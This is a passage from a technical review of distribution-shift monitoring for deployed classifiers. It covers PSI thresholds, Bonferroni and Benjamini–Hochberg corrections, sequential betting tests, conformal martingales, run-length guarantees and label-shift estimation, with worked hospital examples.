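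If the PSI cut-off is adjusted for sample size, even trivial changes can trigger alarms in large samples. With two samples of a million and ten bins, the 5% cut-off falls to 0.00003. In *A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures*, du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) see merit in both rules of thumb and significance tests, but they note that rules of thumb are hard to justify statistically and that p-values are doubtful guides with the large samples common in banking. A significance level controls alarms caused by chance, but preventing alarms about trivial changes requires a separate decision about how large a change must be to matter.

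### Many features at once

Suppose a monitor tests 14 independent features, each at the 5% level. The chance of at least one false alarm in a round is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. The Bonferroni correction lowers the level for each feature to 0.05/14, or 0.36%, which reduces the chance for the whole round to 4.9%.

The correction also reduces power. With a window of 400 patients, if the hospital's marker is one of 14 features, the threshold for its share rises from 3.7 to 5.5 percentage points, and power to detect the outbreak falls from 94% to 76%. With a window of 100 patients, power falls from just under half to 18%.

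Real features are rarely independent. When features are correlated, their false alarms tend to coincide, which usually brings the uncorrected rate below 51%. The Bonferroni correction still keeps the rate at or below 5%, but it may be stricter than necessary. If all 14 features were copies of one another, the corrected rate would be only 0.36%. A test that compares whole cases, such as MMD, gives a single p-value and needs no correction for the number of features.

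The correction also needs accurate probabilities for very rare results, where the chi-squared formula for PSI is least accurate. With a cut-off of 0.25 and 100 records, the formula gives a false alarm in 4% of rounds for 14 features, while the rate that Potgieter and colleagues simulated gives 11%.

Ba recommends the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead. It sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most 0.05 · k/K, and flags the k features with the smallest values. Suppose two of 14 features have p-values of 0.005 and 0.006 and the rest are large. Bonferroni flags neither, because both values exceed 0.05/14, or 0.0036. Benjamini–Hochberg flags both, because 0.006 is below 2 · 0.05/14, or 0.0071.

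For independent features, the procedure limits the expected share of false flags among all flags to 5%. When no feature has changed, every flag is false, so the chance of a false alarm in the round is also at most 5%. But when some features have changed, the procedure flags more of the unchanged ones than Bonferroni would. Both methods control error only within a single round, and Ba calculates that 52 weekly rounds at 5% give a 93% chance of at least one false alarm.

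### Checking the calculations against Singh's counts

Singh simulated 30 days without a shift, so these formulas can be compared with actual counts. The census data have 14 features, and the stated settings were ten equal-frequency bins and a PSI cut-off of 0.2. The table assumes that a single feature above the cut-off triggers an alarm. Its fourth column gives the prediction for a single feature with 30 bins.

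| Records a day | Chance that one feature with 10 bins passes 0.2 | Predicted alarm days, 14 features with 10 bins | Predicted alarm days, one feature with 30 bins | Alarm days reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35% | 29.9 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 100 | 1.8% | 6.7 | 26.8 | 29.0 |
| 150 | 0.04% | 0.2 | 12.4 | 12.2 |
| 200 | under 0.001% | 0.0 | 2.5 | 1.6 |

The prediction for ten bins is accurate at 50 records but much too low above 50 records. Error in the chi-squared formula explains only part of the gap. Even if the true chance of an alarm at 100 records were three times the calculated chance, 14 features would produce about 16 alarm days, fewer than the actual 29.

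More bins would explain the counts better, since a single feature with 30 bins comes close to the reported figure at every batch size. The census data include both numbers and categories, and software that gave each category its own bin could easily create that many, some of them nearly empty. The paper states ten bins throughout, so this explanation is an inference from the counts. Either way, Singh's advice that PSI is suitable above about 200 records a day does not carry over to other monitors, because the safe batch size depends on the cut-off, the number of bins and the number of features.

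Singh's results for the other tests warrant more caution. According to the text, the Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the tables give identical counts with and without it for every corrected test at all ten batch sizes. The corrected level for 14 features should also be 0.05/14, or 0.0036, but the paper gives 0.007, which is 0.05/7.

The uncorrected counts are implausible too. Fourteen independent Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests at 5% should raise an alarm on about 15 of 30 days, and correlation between features is unlikely to reduce that to the 0.2 days reported at 200 records. An overall false alarm rate of 0.7% a day would produce 0.21 alarm days in 30. Averaged over the ten batch sizes, the tables give 0.22 for Kolmogorov–Smirnov and 0.18 for MMD, so both sets of results probably come from runs at the stricter level. They therefore cannot be used to judge how much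 the correction helps or what its drawbacks are.

A detector may also raise few false alarms because it rarely raises any alarm. When Singh gradually shifted the ages in the data by 20 years, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised an alarm on 90% of days in the drift period, while MMD raised none.

### A procedure for setting the threshold

A team can avoid most of these faults by setting the threshold from its own data. The team decides what size of change matters, collects a reference sample that covers normal variation, measures how much the test statistic varies without a shift, and sets one false alarm rate for all features together. Correlated records and a small reference sample can undermine every one of these steps.

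Before looking at new data, the team should choose a minimum effect size, the smallest difference worth acting on. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021) describes a commercial tool that tests whether two averages differ by more than a distance the user sets. If the hospital chooses to ignore rises in high markers of up to 3 percentage points, it needs an observed rise of about 6.3 points in a window of 400 patients to be reasonably sure that the true rise is larger than 3. It then catches the outbreak in 63% of weeks. With 4,000 patients, an observed rise of 4 points is enough, and the hospital almost never misses the outbreak. With a minimum effect size, larger windows improve detection without producing alarms about trivial changes.

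Potgieter and colleagues apply the same principle to bins. A bank states how far the share in any bin may move, and the method calculates how large the test statistic could become by chance if every bin had moved that far. Their statistic, Σ (q − p)² / p, is close to PSI when shifts are small. With ten equal bins, 10,000 records and a tolerance of one percentage point, its 5% threshold is about 0.014, compared with 0.0017 for a test with no tolerance.

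Their suggested default for the tolerance is less convincing because it is a multiple of the standard error, so it shrinks as the sample grows. With 20 equal bins and the setting from their banking examples, the tolerance falls from 0.15 points at 10,000 records to 0.015 points at a million, which brings back the trivial alarms. A team should base the tolerance on consequences instead.

A minimum effect size does not make every remaining alarm useful. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a credit model that uses the number of recent enquiries about each customer. If a new lender enters the market and makes an enquiry about everyone for marketing purposes, every count rises by one while nobody's risk changes. That shift is large enough to exceed any reasonable tolerance.

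Correlated records make the method overconfident about whether a change exceeds the tolerance. If the hospital's 400 clustered patients carry only as much information as 100 independent ones, the required rise is 9.6 points instead of 6.3. A small reference sample also adds uncertainty. With only 400 reference patients, the required rise is 7.5 points even if all patients are independent.

The reference sample should cover the weekly and seasonal variation the team considers normal. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) gives the example of a classifier for photographs of animals, where the light changes through the day. A plain test of whether the two distributions are equal would raise an alarm at every step.

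Pooling a year of data does not solve this problem by itself. Suppose the hospital's share of high markers is 15% in summer and 19% in winter, so the yearly average is 17%. If the hospital compares each winter week with that average, it raises an alarm in about 20% of winter weeks when it tests 400 patients a week, and in 91% when it tests 4,000. It should compare winter weeks with earlier winter weeks, or use a method that allows for the season. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (2022) proposes such a method, based on MMD. The user names a context that may vary, such as the time of day, and the detector responds only to differences that the context cannot explain.

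Matching by season leaves fewer reference records for each comparison. It also reveals a correlation that a large sample can hide. Records from the same winter share that winter's conditions, so even 100,000 of them can't show how much winters vary. If that winter was unusually mild, an ordinary one may raise an alarm.

The team can use a permutation test to measure how much PSI or MMD varies without a shift. The test needs enough shuffles to produce a p-value as small as the significance level. Singh used 100 shuffles for MMD, which with the usual formula gives a minimum p-value of 1/101, or about 0.01. A monitor that tests 14 features separately at about 0.36% each would need at least 279 shuffles.

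The hospital also has to shuffle whole households and care homes, as Roschewitz and colleagues shuffled whole examinations, or the threshold will be too low. If the reference sample contains only a few clusters, there are too few ways to rearrange them for a reliable p-value.

Another option is to simulate windows without a shift. Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise (2022), in *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates*, start with N reference records. Their software picks W of them at random to act as a window, compares them with the other N − W, and repeats this many times. The threshold for a single check is the value that 5% of the results exceed. In use, the detector compares each real window with a reference sample of N − W records, so that the sample sizes match those in the simulation.

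The simpler method of comparing the simulated windows with the full reference sample would make the two look too similar, because they would share records. With 1,000 reference patients and windows of 400 drawn with replacement, the resulting threshold for the share of high markers would give a false alarm rate of about 10% instead of 5%.

Random draws break up clusters just as shuffling does. The hospital can avoid this by using real past weeks as its windows, which also preserves seasonal variation. However, a year supplies only 52 weeks, which is enough to set a rough 5% threshold but not a 0.36% threshold, which ordinary weeks would exceed by chance only about once in five years. If some of the past weeks contained a real shift, the threshold will be too high and the detector will miss similar shifts later.

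The team can also use simulated windows to correct for testing many features. It records the smallest p-value among the 14 features in each window, then sets the threshold so that only 5% of windows have a smallest p-value below it. Each simulated record keeps all its features together, so the threshold accounts for correlation between features and is less strict than Bonferroni when they are correlated. The method still requires simulated windows that vary as much as real ones, and windows made by drawing randomly from clustered records vary less.

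A small reference sample causes another problem when the hospital reuses it every week. Suppose the hospital has 400 reference patients and sets the threshold at 5.2 points, which gives a 5% false alarm rate for the difference between two samples of that size. If the reference sample contains exactly 17% high markers, the true share, the false alarm rate is 0.6% a week. If it contains 20%, the rate is 12% every week, because the same error enters every comparison. The 5% is an average over all the reference samples the hospital might have drawn. Cobb and colleagues point out that a user needs the rate for the sample actually in use. More simulation from the same 400 patients cannot supply that rate, because the hospital cannot tell from them that their share is 3 points too high. With 10,000 reference patients, the rate would stay between about 4.6% and 6.3% even if their share were two standard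 deviations off.

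## Checking every day without accumulating false alarms

The Bonferroni correction keeps the false alarm rate for 14 independent features at 4.9%, but only for a single round of tests. If the monitor runs every day, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.951³⁰, or about 78%, and the average run length (the mean time until a false alarm) is about 20 days.

False alarms also accumulate when each day's test uses all the data collected so far instead of a fresh batch. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated streams of yes-or-no outcomes and computed a standard lower confidence bound for the average, which should exceed the true average only 10% of the time. The bound stayed within that error rate when they computed it once, at a sample size fixed in advance. When they recomputed it as each stream grew to 1,000 outcomes, the share of streams with at least one wrong bound soon passed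 10%.

One way to limit false alarms is to divide a total error budget among the checks. If monitoring has no end date, the shares have to shrink over time. For example, the k-th check can use a level of 0.05 · 6/(π²k²), because these levels add up to 5%. The hundredth check then uses a level of 0.0003%. For the hospital's window of 400 patients, this raises the threshold for the share of high markers from 3.7 to 8.8 percentage points and lowers the chance of catching the outbreak at that check from 94% to about 20%.

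### Two kinds of guarantee

Let T be the time of the first alarm, and suppose nothing changes, so that any alarm is false. A team can require the probability of ever raising an alarm, P(T < ∞), to be at most α, or require the average run length, which is the expected value of T, to be at least γ.

*Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) explains that no detector can have both a finite average run length and a useful bound on the probability of ever raising a false alarm. A detector with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm each day, independent of other days, has an average run length of 1,000 days and is certain to raise a false alarm eventually. If a detector instead has a 95% chance of never raising one, its average run length is infinite.

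Bhattacharyya and Ramdas recommend bounding the chance of ever raising a false alarm when the consequences of one are unacceptable, and using average run length when a team can tolerate occasional false alarms. A hospital that would withdraw its classifier after an alarm needs the stricter bound. A team that would spend an afternoon investigating and then restart the monitor can use the average run length to plan its workload. Restarting also weakens the stricter bound, since every restart brings a new 5% chance of a false alarm.

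*Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) describes a compromise that bounds the chance of a false alarm within a fixed period. This suits a classifier that developers replace every year.

A long average run length doesn't rule out early false alarms. A detector that alarms on the first day half the time and otherwise waits 2,000 days has an average run length of about 1,000 days, but few teams would accept it. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) therefore adds a limit on the chance of a false alarm by any given time. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas's run-length detectors also have such a limit. If one of them has an average run length of at least γ checks, its chance of a false alarm in the first m checks is at most m/γ. With daily checks and a γ of 1,000, that is at most 3% in the first 30 days.

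*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that the stricter bound, which controls the probability of a false alarm, often delays the detection of real changes.

### Testing by betting

Testing by betting accumulates evidence from one check to the next. Suppose a team tolerates an error rate of 10% and learns the correct labels one at a time. Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the classifier will make errors. Each error multiplies the gambler's wealth by 2.8, and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.8. If the error rate is r, the average multiplier is

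2.8r + 0.8(1 − r) = 1 + 2(r − 0.1)

This equals 1 when r is 10% and is smaller when r is lower, so wealth does not grow on average while the classifier stays within the tolerance.

The team raises an alarm when the gambler's wealth reaches 20. The gambler starts with 1 unit and can never go into debt. If the chance of ever reaching 20 were above 5%, a gambler who stopped there would finish with more than 0.05 × 20 = 1 unit on average, which is impossible in a game with no expected gain. This is a case of Ville's inequality, which limits the chance of ever reaching c in such a game to at most 1/c. The bound holds no matter how often the team checks the results.

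If errors rise to 25%, the average logarithm of the multiplier is 0.25 ln 2.8 + 0.75 ln 0.8, or 0.090. Wealth then tends to grow by about 9% per label and reaches 20 after about 33 labels (ln 20 / 0.090).

At an error rate of 15%, the classifier has exceeded the tolerance, but the same bet tends to lose because the average logarithm of the multiplier is now −0.035. The average multiplier is 1.10, but a few runs with very large gains account for that average, and wealth shrinks in most runs. A smaller stake works better at this error rate. Multipliers of 1.5 after an error and 0.944 after a correct answer are also fair at 10%, and at 15% they bring wealth to 20 after about 245 labels. At 25%, however, the smaller stake needs 51 labels to reach 20, while the original needs 33.

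Nobody knows the future error rate, so the gambler has to adapt the bets. One way is to put half the money on each of these two bets, which keeps the game fair. Total wealth then reaches 20 after about 38 labels if the error rate is 25%, and after about 300 if it is 15%. The gambler can also choose each stake from earlier results. Ville's inequality holds under any such rule, provided the gambler fixes each bet before seeing the label.

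### Why late changes take longer to detect

The gambler loses money while the classifier works normally. At an error rate of exactly 10%, a gambler making the larger bet typically loses about 9% of their wealth per label, so almost nothing is left after 200 labels. If errors then rise to 25%, the gambler must win back those losses before the alarm is raised, which happens about 250 labels after the rise instead of 33. If the rise comes after 2,000 normal labels, the alarm takes about 2,200 more labels.

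Restarting detectors avoid this by adding a new gambler, with 1 unit of money, at every label. If M is the total wealth of all the gamblers, each label changes it to

M_new = (1 + M_old) × multiplier

A gambler who joins just after the change has no losses to recover. The guarantee is now about the average run length, which is the expected number of labels before a false alarm. After t labels the gamblers have brought in t units, so if nothing has changed, their expected total wealth is at most t. Raising an alarm when the total reaches 1,000 therefore gives an average run length of at least 1,000 labels. In the example, the gambler who joins just after the change typically reaches 1,000 within about 77 labels, however late the change comes.

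This is the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure. A related one, CUSUM, tracks the richest gambler's wealth instead of the total. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) extends both to data without assuming the form of its distribution, with guarantees that don't rely on large samples.

A longer average run length adds little detection delay. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) shows that the delay of these procedures grows in proportion to the logarithm of the average run length. In the example, raising the threshold from 1,000 to 10,000 adds about 26 labels to the delay.

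Bhattacharyya and Ramdas also found a way to restart while still bounding the probability of ever raising a false alarm. They give later gamblers smaller stakes, so that the stakes never total more than 1 unit. In the example, if the k-th stake is proportional to 1/k^1.1, a change after 2,000 normal labels triggers an alarm about 150 labels later, compared with 2,200 for the single gambler.

Their own simulation used 50 streams of bell-curve data whose mean rose by 1.2 standard deviations. Restarting cut the median delay by a factor of about 350 compared with an older method by Vladimir Vovk when the change came at the latest point tested. The advantage was smaller for earlier changes.

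### Tracking the error rate with labels

Podkopaev and Ramdas use sequential bounds to build a monitor that alarms only when performance has fallen past a tolerance ε. From a labelled reference sample, it computes an upper bound U on the classifier's normal error rate. From the new labels, it computes a lower bound L on the current error rate and updates it as labels arrive. In the betting version, L is the lowest error rate that a gambler betting against it has not yet refuted. The monitor raises an alarm when

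L > U + ε

If U has a 2.5% chance of being too low, and L has a 2.5% chance of ever being too high, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. This guarantee holds even though the reference error rate is only an estimate. It requires independent cases and a loss with a fixed maximum. An error count has a fixed maximum, and so does the Brier score, which would let the team track the accuracy of the classifier's probabilities.

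Uncertainty about the reference makes the monitor less sensitive. In a simulation with 1,000 reference labels, U was about 2.5 percentage points above the observed error rate. With a tolerance of 5 points, L had to be about 7.5 points above that rate to trigger an alarm.

The researchers then tested the monitor on altered images. In the first test, a small neural network classified handwritten digits in batches of 50, and the researchers tolerated a 10-point drop in accuracy. Over 50 runs, moving the digits within the frame consistently lowered accuracy enough to raise an alarm, although to a person it looks like the mildest of the three changes tested. Motion blur and added zigzag lines did not. In a second test, the classifier gave a set of possible labels for each colour photograph. The researchers tolerated a 5-point drop in how often the set contained the correct label, and only the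 thickest of three levels of fog consistently caused a larger drop.

If the error rate keeps changing, the betting bound no longer applies. Podkopaev and Ramdas then use a different bound, on the average error rate since monitoring began, but that average responds slowly to a late change. Suppose the error rate is 10% for 1,000 labels and then jumps to 25%. The average takes another 500 labels to reach 15%, before allowing for uncertainty.

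Starting a new test at every label solves this, but it again replaces the bound on the probability of ever raising a false alarm with a bound on the average run length. If each test has a false alarm probability of δ, the average run length is at least 1/δ. A δ of 5% therefore guarantees an average of only 20 labels before a false alarm, and a team that wants 1,000 has to set δ to 0.1%.

Late labels delay the alarm in every version. Some newer sequential monitors replace missing labels with predictions, which introduces prediction errors.

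### Betting on ranks

A conformal test martingale needs no estimate of the normal error rate. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, like wealth in a fair game. The monitor scores how strange each new case is, for example by the gap between the prediction and the correct answer, and ranks that score among the earlier ones. The p-value is the share of scores at least as large as the new one, with ties broken at random.

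If the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. A gambler who expects strange cases can place a bet that multiplies their wealth by 1 − (p − 0.5), so a p-value of 0.05 multiplies it by 1.45 and one of 0.95 multiplies it by 0.55. Ville's inequality bounds the chance of ever raising a false alarm, and the bound holds exactly even with a small reference sample.

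The guarantee covers only false alarms raised when nothing has changed. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated two slow changes in class proportions, one that barely affected accuracy and one that badly damaged it, and the martingales behaved similarly in both cases.

The martingales could also miss serious damage. If the shift was already present at the start, wealth never grew, because the shifted cases were exchangeable with one another. With 100 normal cases first, only a small fraction of 50 runs detected a shift that lowered accuracy by more than 10 points, because shifted cases joined the comparison group until later ones no longer looked unusual. Detectors with a rolling reference sample have the same weakness, since the reference and the window being tested may eventually both come from after the change.

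In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent alarms about harmless covariate shift by running a second martingale on the inputs alone. When this martingale detects a change, the main monitor starts giving more weight to old cases that resemble the new inputs. A case that would have been unusual in the old population may then be ordinary, so it no longer adds to the evidence for an alarm. If the main monitor still raises an alarm, either the link from input to label has changed or the inputs have moved too far for the adjustment to work. An alarm without any detected change in the inputs suggests concept shift.

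In an experiment with US data on medical spending, the researchers changed the mix of people after the first 500 of 3,000 cases. The model's prediction intervals still contained the correct answer at least 90% of the time, as intended. Averaged over 200 repeats, the ordinary martingale crossed its alarm threshold, but the weighted one did not. In a test on photographs, the weighted monitor raised an alarm for severe changes in brightness but not for mild or moderate ones.

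The guarantee assumes exact weights, but in practice a classifier estimates them from the data. Poor estimates can cause an alarm under a pure covariate shift, and the paper leaves the effect of approximate weights to future work. The theory also requires that the order of past cases carry no extra information about the next one. The first four versions of the paper omitted this condition, and the authors found the gap when they used the language model Claude Opus 5 to review the proofs. The condition holds automatically for the covariate shift they test, so their experimental results remain valid.

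Prinster and colleagues also compared detection speed under harmful concept shift. The table gives the average number of cases between the change and the alarm.

| Data | Weighted martingale, at most 1% chance of ever alarming falsely | Podkopaev and Ramdas, same guarantee | Weighted martingale with restarts, average run length 20,000 | Podkopaev and Ramdas with restarts, same guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
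| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

The martingale detected the change three to five times as fast under the stricter guarantee, but restarting Podkopaev and Ramdas's method removed most of that advantage. This suggests that much of their method's delay came from averaging in normal cases from before the change. The comparison also set the tolerance for extra error to zero, which ignores the main reason to choose their method. A team that can say how much extra error it will accept should use their method, with restarts, because a martingale's wealth doesn't measure extra error.

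### Betting without labels

Betting on whether the data have changed doesn't require labels. Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, pair each new input with a random old one and have a neural network guess which is newer. If nothing has changed, the network has a 50% chance of being right. A correct guess multiplies wealth by 1.46 and a wrong one by 0.54. An alarm sounds when wealth reaches 100, which can happen after 13 correct guesses in a row. This threshold keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 1%.

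The researchers tested the monitor on a simulated aircraft steering by camera and on a robot in the laboratory, under gradually worsening conditions. It detected the change before the system failed, and up to 11 times as fast as an earlier method. The guarantee requires that the data be exchangeable and that the chance of a correct guess stay at 50% whatever the earlier results were. Reusing a small set of old inputs can violate the second condition, because any peculiarity of the set affects every guess.

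Zhou and colleagues use betting to avoid the trade-off between narrow and broad measures of change. At each step, their monitor looks for the most likely change in the data so far and trains a classifier to tell cases before it from cases after it. This classifier scores the next case x, and the multiplier is

1 + 0.5 × (score of x − average score of m reference cases)

Restarts then give a minimum average run length. The team can make the search as flexible as it likes, provided the search never uses the reference cases or the case it is about to score.

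One version uses a language model to suggest yes-or-no questions about the data. In restaurant reviews where mentions of ambience rose from 52% to 88%, this version soon found the right question and detected the change faster than the other practical monitors. A fixed monitor that the researchers had designed to track ambience was slow, because their written description of the change did not closely match how it appeared in the data.

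The researchers also used notes from an AI scribe, a program that drafts clinical notes, in a rheumatology department at the University of California, San Francisco. The vendor had updated the model in February 2026 without disclosing what changed. The monitors examined the edits that clinicians made to each draft, using 300 notes from the 60 days before the update and 190 from the 60 days after. All the adaptive monitors detected the update substantially faster than the fixed ones. Those that used general numerical summaries of the text, alone or combined with the questions, were the fastest, probably because the update changed the whole structure of the notes.

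The questions were more useful for finding out what had changed. On average, the answer to questions about unneeded content, such as introductory sentences or redundant sections, was "yes" for 79% of notes before the update and 60% after it. Clinicians also reported that the new drafts were better organised. The alarm had therefore detected a real change, but the change was an improvement, and no guarantee about average run length prevents alarms of that kind.

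The run-length guarantee is approximate because it relies on an average score estimated from m reference cases. It becomes exact as m grows. In simulations, 30 reference cases were enough for target run lengths up to 10,000, but 10 were too few for a target of 10,000.

These results are averages over many reference samples, and a particular sample can do much worse. In one of the simulations, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.22, so the average of 30 scores has a standard error of 0.04. About one sample in six has an average at least that much too low. An error of 0.04 tends to make wealth grow by about 1.4% per case even though nothing has changed, so a detector with a target run length of 10,000 cases raises a false alarm within a few hundred. Samples whose average is too high give very long run lengths, which keep the overall average high. The problem is smaller when the monitor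 keeps changing what it tests for, because the errors then partly cancel. Even so, a team with more than 30 reference cases should use all of them.

### Thresholds with a known run length

The methods described so far guarantee a minimum average run length, but the actual average may be far higher, which slows detection. Cobb and colleagues instead aim to match a chosen average run length exactly. They also aim to make false alarms equally likely at every step, so that an alarm on the first day can be interpreted the same way as one on the thousandth.

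A sliding-window detector compares a fixed reference sample with the latest W cases and repeats the test after every new case. Consecutive windows share all but one case, so if one window passes the test, the next probably will too. With a constant threshold, false alarms are therefore more likely at the start than later, and the average run length is unknown.

To correct this, the software draws many short artificial streams from the reference data. For a target run length of 1,000, it sets the first threshold so that one stream in 1,000 exceeds it, then discards those streams. It sets the second threshold so that one in 1,000 of the remaining streams exceeds it, and so on. After W steps the threshold no longer needs to change.

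With 1,000 reference cases, windows of 25 and target run lengths between 128 and 1,024, the average run length was about 1% off target. Two earlier methods were typically off by 15% to 25%. In a larger test, Cobb and colleagues treated tissue scans from three hospitals as normal and scans from a fourth as shifted. They used 20,000 reference scans and aimed for an average run length of 5,000. Over 15,000 runs without a shift, the detector processed an average of 4,949 scans before a false alarm. After a switch to the fourth hospital, it took an average of 53 scans to raise an alarm.

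These run lengths count individual cases. A hospital that sees 400 patients a week and accepts one false alarm every two years on average needs a target of about 41,600 cases. Even then, it has about a 39% chance of a false alarm in the first year, because false alarms are equally likely at every step.

The method assumes independent cases and a large reference sample. The 1% figure is again an average over many reference samples, but the pooled run lengths closely followed the intended distribution, which would be unlikely if the false alarm rate varied widely between samples. This result does not show that the rate is similarly stable for small reference samples.

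### Related records

Dependence between cases undermines all of these guarantees, including those that allow for an estimated reference. Suppose patients arrive in pairs from the same household, and the classifier is always right about both or wrong about both. The error rate is still 10%, but the gambler wins or loses twice on every result, so the gambler's wealth is the square of what it would be with one bet per household. It reaches 20 when one bet per household would have brought it to about 4.5, and the chance of that can be as high as 1/4.5, or 22%, instead of 5%.

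The hospital can restore the 5% bound by betting once per household on the average of that household's results. Slower variation, such as seasonal change, is harder to remove. A bet is fair only if the expected error rate, given everything that has happened so far, stays within the tolerance. If the error rate is normally 8% in summer and 12% in winter, a tolerance of 10% will eventually produce an alarm in an ordinary winter. The team has to set the tolerance for the worst season it considers normal, or compare each season with its own reference.

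Conformal martingales have no tolerance to adjust, so any seasonal pattern in the scores counts as evidence of change. The thresholds that Cobb and colleagues get from randomly drawn streams will also be too low when records are related to one another.

The experiments give little evidence of how large these effects are in practice, because random sampling removes most of the dependence. Zhou and colleagues, for example, drew the scribe notes at random from each 60-day period, which broke up any sequences of notes from the same clinician or week. Before relying on a stated run length, a team should test its monitor on past records from a period when the classifier was known to work, keeping them in their original order, and count the alarms.

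## When the class proportions change

A monitor can use a classifier's outputs to detect label shift and to estimate the new class proportions, with error bars, without any labels. Staff can then see how large the change is before they act. Both the detection and the estimate assume that only the class proportions have changed.

Suppose the hospital has a second classifier, which looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. It flags 90% of ill patients (its true positive rate, or TPR) and 10% of healthy ones (its false positive rate, or FPR). Normally 10% of patients are ill, so of every 1,000 patients it flags 90 who are ill and 90 who are healthy, or 18% in all.

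### Why a change in prevalence matters

Under label shift, both rates stay the same. If π is the share of patients who are ill, then, as *Transductive Model Selection under Prior Probability Shift* (2025) sets out,

accuracy = TPR · π + (1 − FPR) · (1 − π)

Here TPR and 1 − FPR are both 90%, so accuracy is 90% at any prevalence. A monitor that tracked only total mistakes could not detect a label shift.

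Doctors would still notice the change, because precision, the share of flagged patients who are ill, depends on prevalence. Precision is 50% when 10% of patients have pneumonia and 61% when 15% do. When only 5% do, it falls to 32%, so about two in three flags are wrong.

Decisions that depend on a probability threshold suffer too. Suppose doctors start treatment when the chance of pneumonia exceeds 55%. If prevalence rises to 15%, the classifier still gives flagged patients a 50% chance, so they go untreated although their real chance is 61%. The hospital can correct the probability without retraining anything:

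new odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)]

For a flagged patient, the odds rise from 1 to 1.59, so the probability rises from 50% to 61%. The shift matters less where every flagged patient gets the same confirming test regardless of probability, although the laboratory's workload still changes.

Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, measured these effects on 30 medical image tasks. As the class proportions moved further from those in development, the classifiers' probabilities became less accurate, and decision thresholds tuned on the old data were no longer the best. The F1 score, which depends on precision, differed from its validation value by up to 0.46. Recalibrating to the new proportions cut the expected cost of decisions by 25% on average.

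Some shifts do much more harm than others. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026), keeping a fixed confidence threshold did little harm on average over 200 simulated changes in class proportions, but a single change could raise the error rate among accepted cases by up to 35 percentage points.

### Working back from flags to prevalence

The share of patients that the classifier flags is

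s = TPR · π + FPR · (1 − π)

and solving for π gives

π = (s − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If the classifier flags 44 of the 200 patients in a window, or 22%, the estimated prevalence is (0.22 − 0.10) / 0.80, or 15%. The 22% flag rate overestimates prevalence because many of the flagged patients are healthy.

An estimate of 15% looks like a large rise from 10%, but the window is small. The standard error of the estimate is

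√(s(1 − s) / n) / (TPR − FPR)

which for n = 200 is 3.7 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about 8% to 22%. It includes the old prevalence, so no alarm is warranted. If the classifier flags 22% of 2,000 patients, the interval narrows to about 13% to 17%, and an alarm is warranted.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, extended this calculation to any number of classes. Let C be the confusion matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the share of cases of class j that the classifier assigns to class i. Let s list the shares of new cases assigned to each class, and let π list the unknown class proportions. Then

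s = Cπ, so π = C⁻¹s

The hospital measures C on old labelled cases and s on new unlabelled ones. The method works even if the classifier is biased or badly calibrated, because C includes its mistakes.

The method works only if the label shift assumption holds, every class in the new data appeared in the old data, and C is invertible. C is not invertible if the classifier cannot distinguish some of the classes, so Lipton and colleagues suggest merging such classes or using the classifier's probabilities instead of its decisions. Epidemiologists had published a forerunner of the estimator in 1966, which Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper.

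The interval of 13% to 17% also assumes the two error rates are known exactly. In practice the hospital estimates them from labelled patients, which adds uncertainty. The table gives approximate 95% intervals around an estimate of 15%, assuming that 10% of the labelled patients were ill.

| TPR and FPR | Labelled patients used to measure them | Window | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | rates known exactly | 200 | 8% to 22% |
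| 90% and 10% | rates known exactly | 2,000 | 13% to 17% |
| 90% and 10% | 1,000 | 2,000 | 12% to 18% |
| 90% and 10% | 200 | 2,000 | 9% to 21% |
| 60% and 30% | rates known exactly | 2,000 | 8% to 22% |
| 60% and 30% | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3% to 27% |

The weaker classifier needs ten times as many patients to match the stronger one, because the formula divides every error by TPR − FPR, which is 0.3 for the weaker classifier and 0.8 for the stronger. When this difference is close to zero, the estimate becomes erratic and can fall below 0% or above 100%. Users then usually set it to the nearest limit.

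With few labelled patients, a larger window barely improves the estimate. Most of the added uncertainty comes from the false positive rate, because most patients are healthy. For the stronger classifier, a one-point error in that rate moves the estimate by about 1.1 points, while the same error in the true positive rate moves it by 0.2.

Even with only 200 labelled patients, the hospital can detect a change in prevalence if it has a long record of past flags, because under label shift any such change alters the share of patients flagged. A rise in flags from 18% to 22% among 2,000 patients is more than four standard errors, and that comparison does not use the error rates. Uncertainty in the error rates makes the size of the change harder to estimate, but does not weaken the evidence that it happened.

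For more than two classes, Lipton and colleagues bound the squared error of the estimated ratios of new to old proportions. The bound shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the sample sizes and grows as 1/σ², where σ is the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix, whose entries here are shares of all cases. A small σ means the classifier barely distinguishes some mixture of classes from another. Even for a perfect classifier, σ equals the share of the rarest class, so rare classes always make the problem harder.

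### Using the classifier's probabilities

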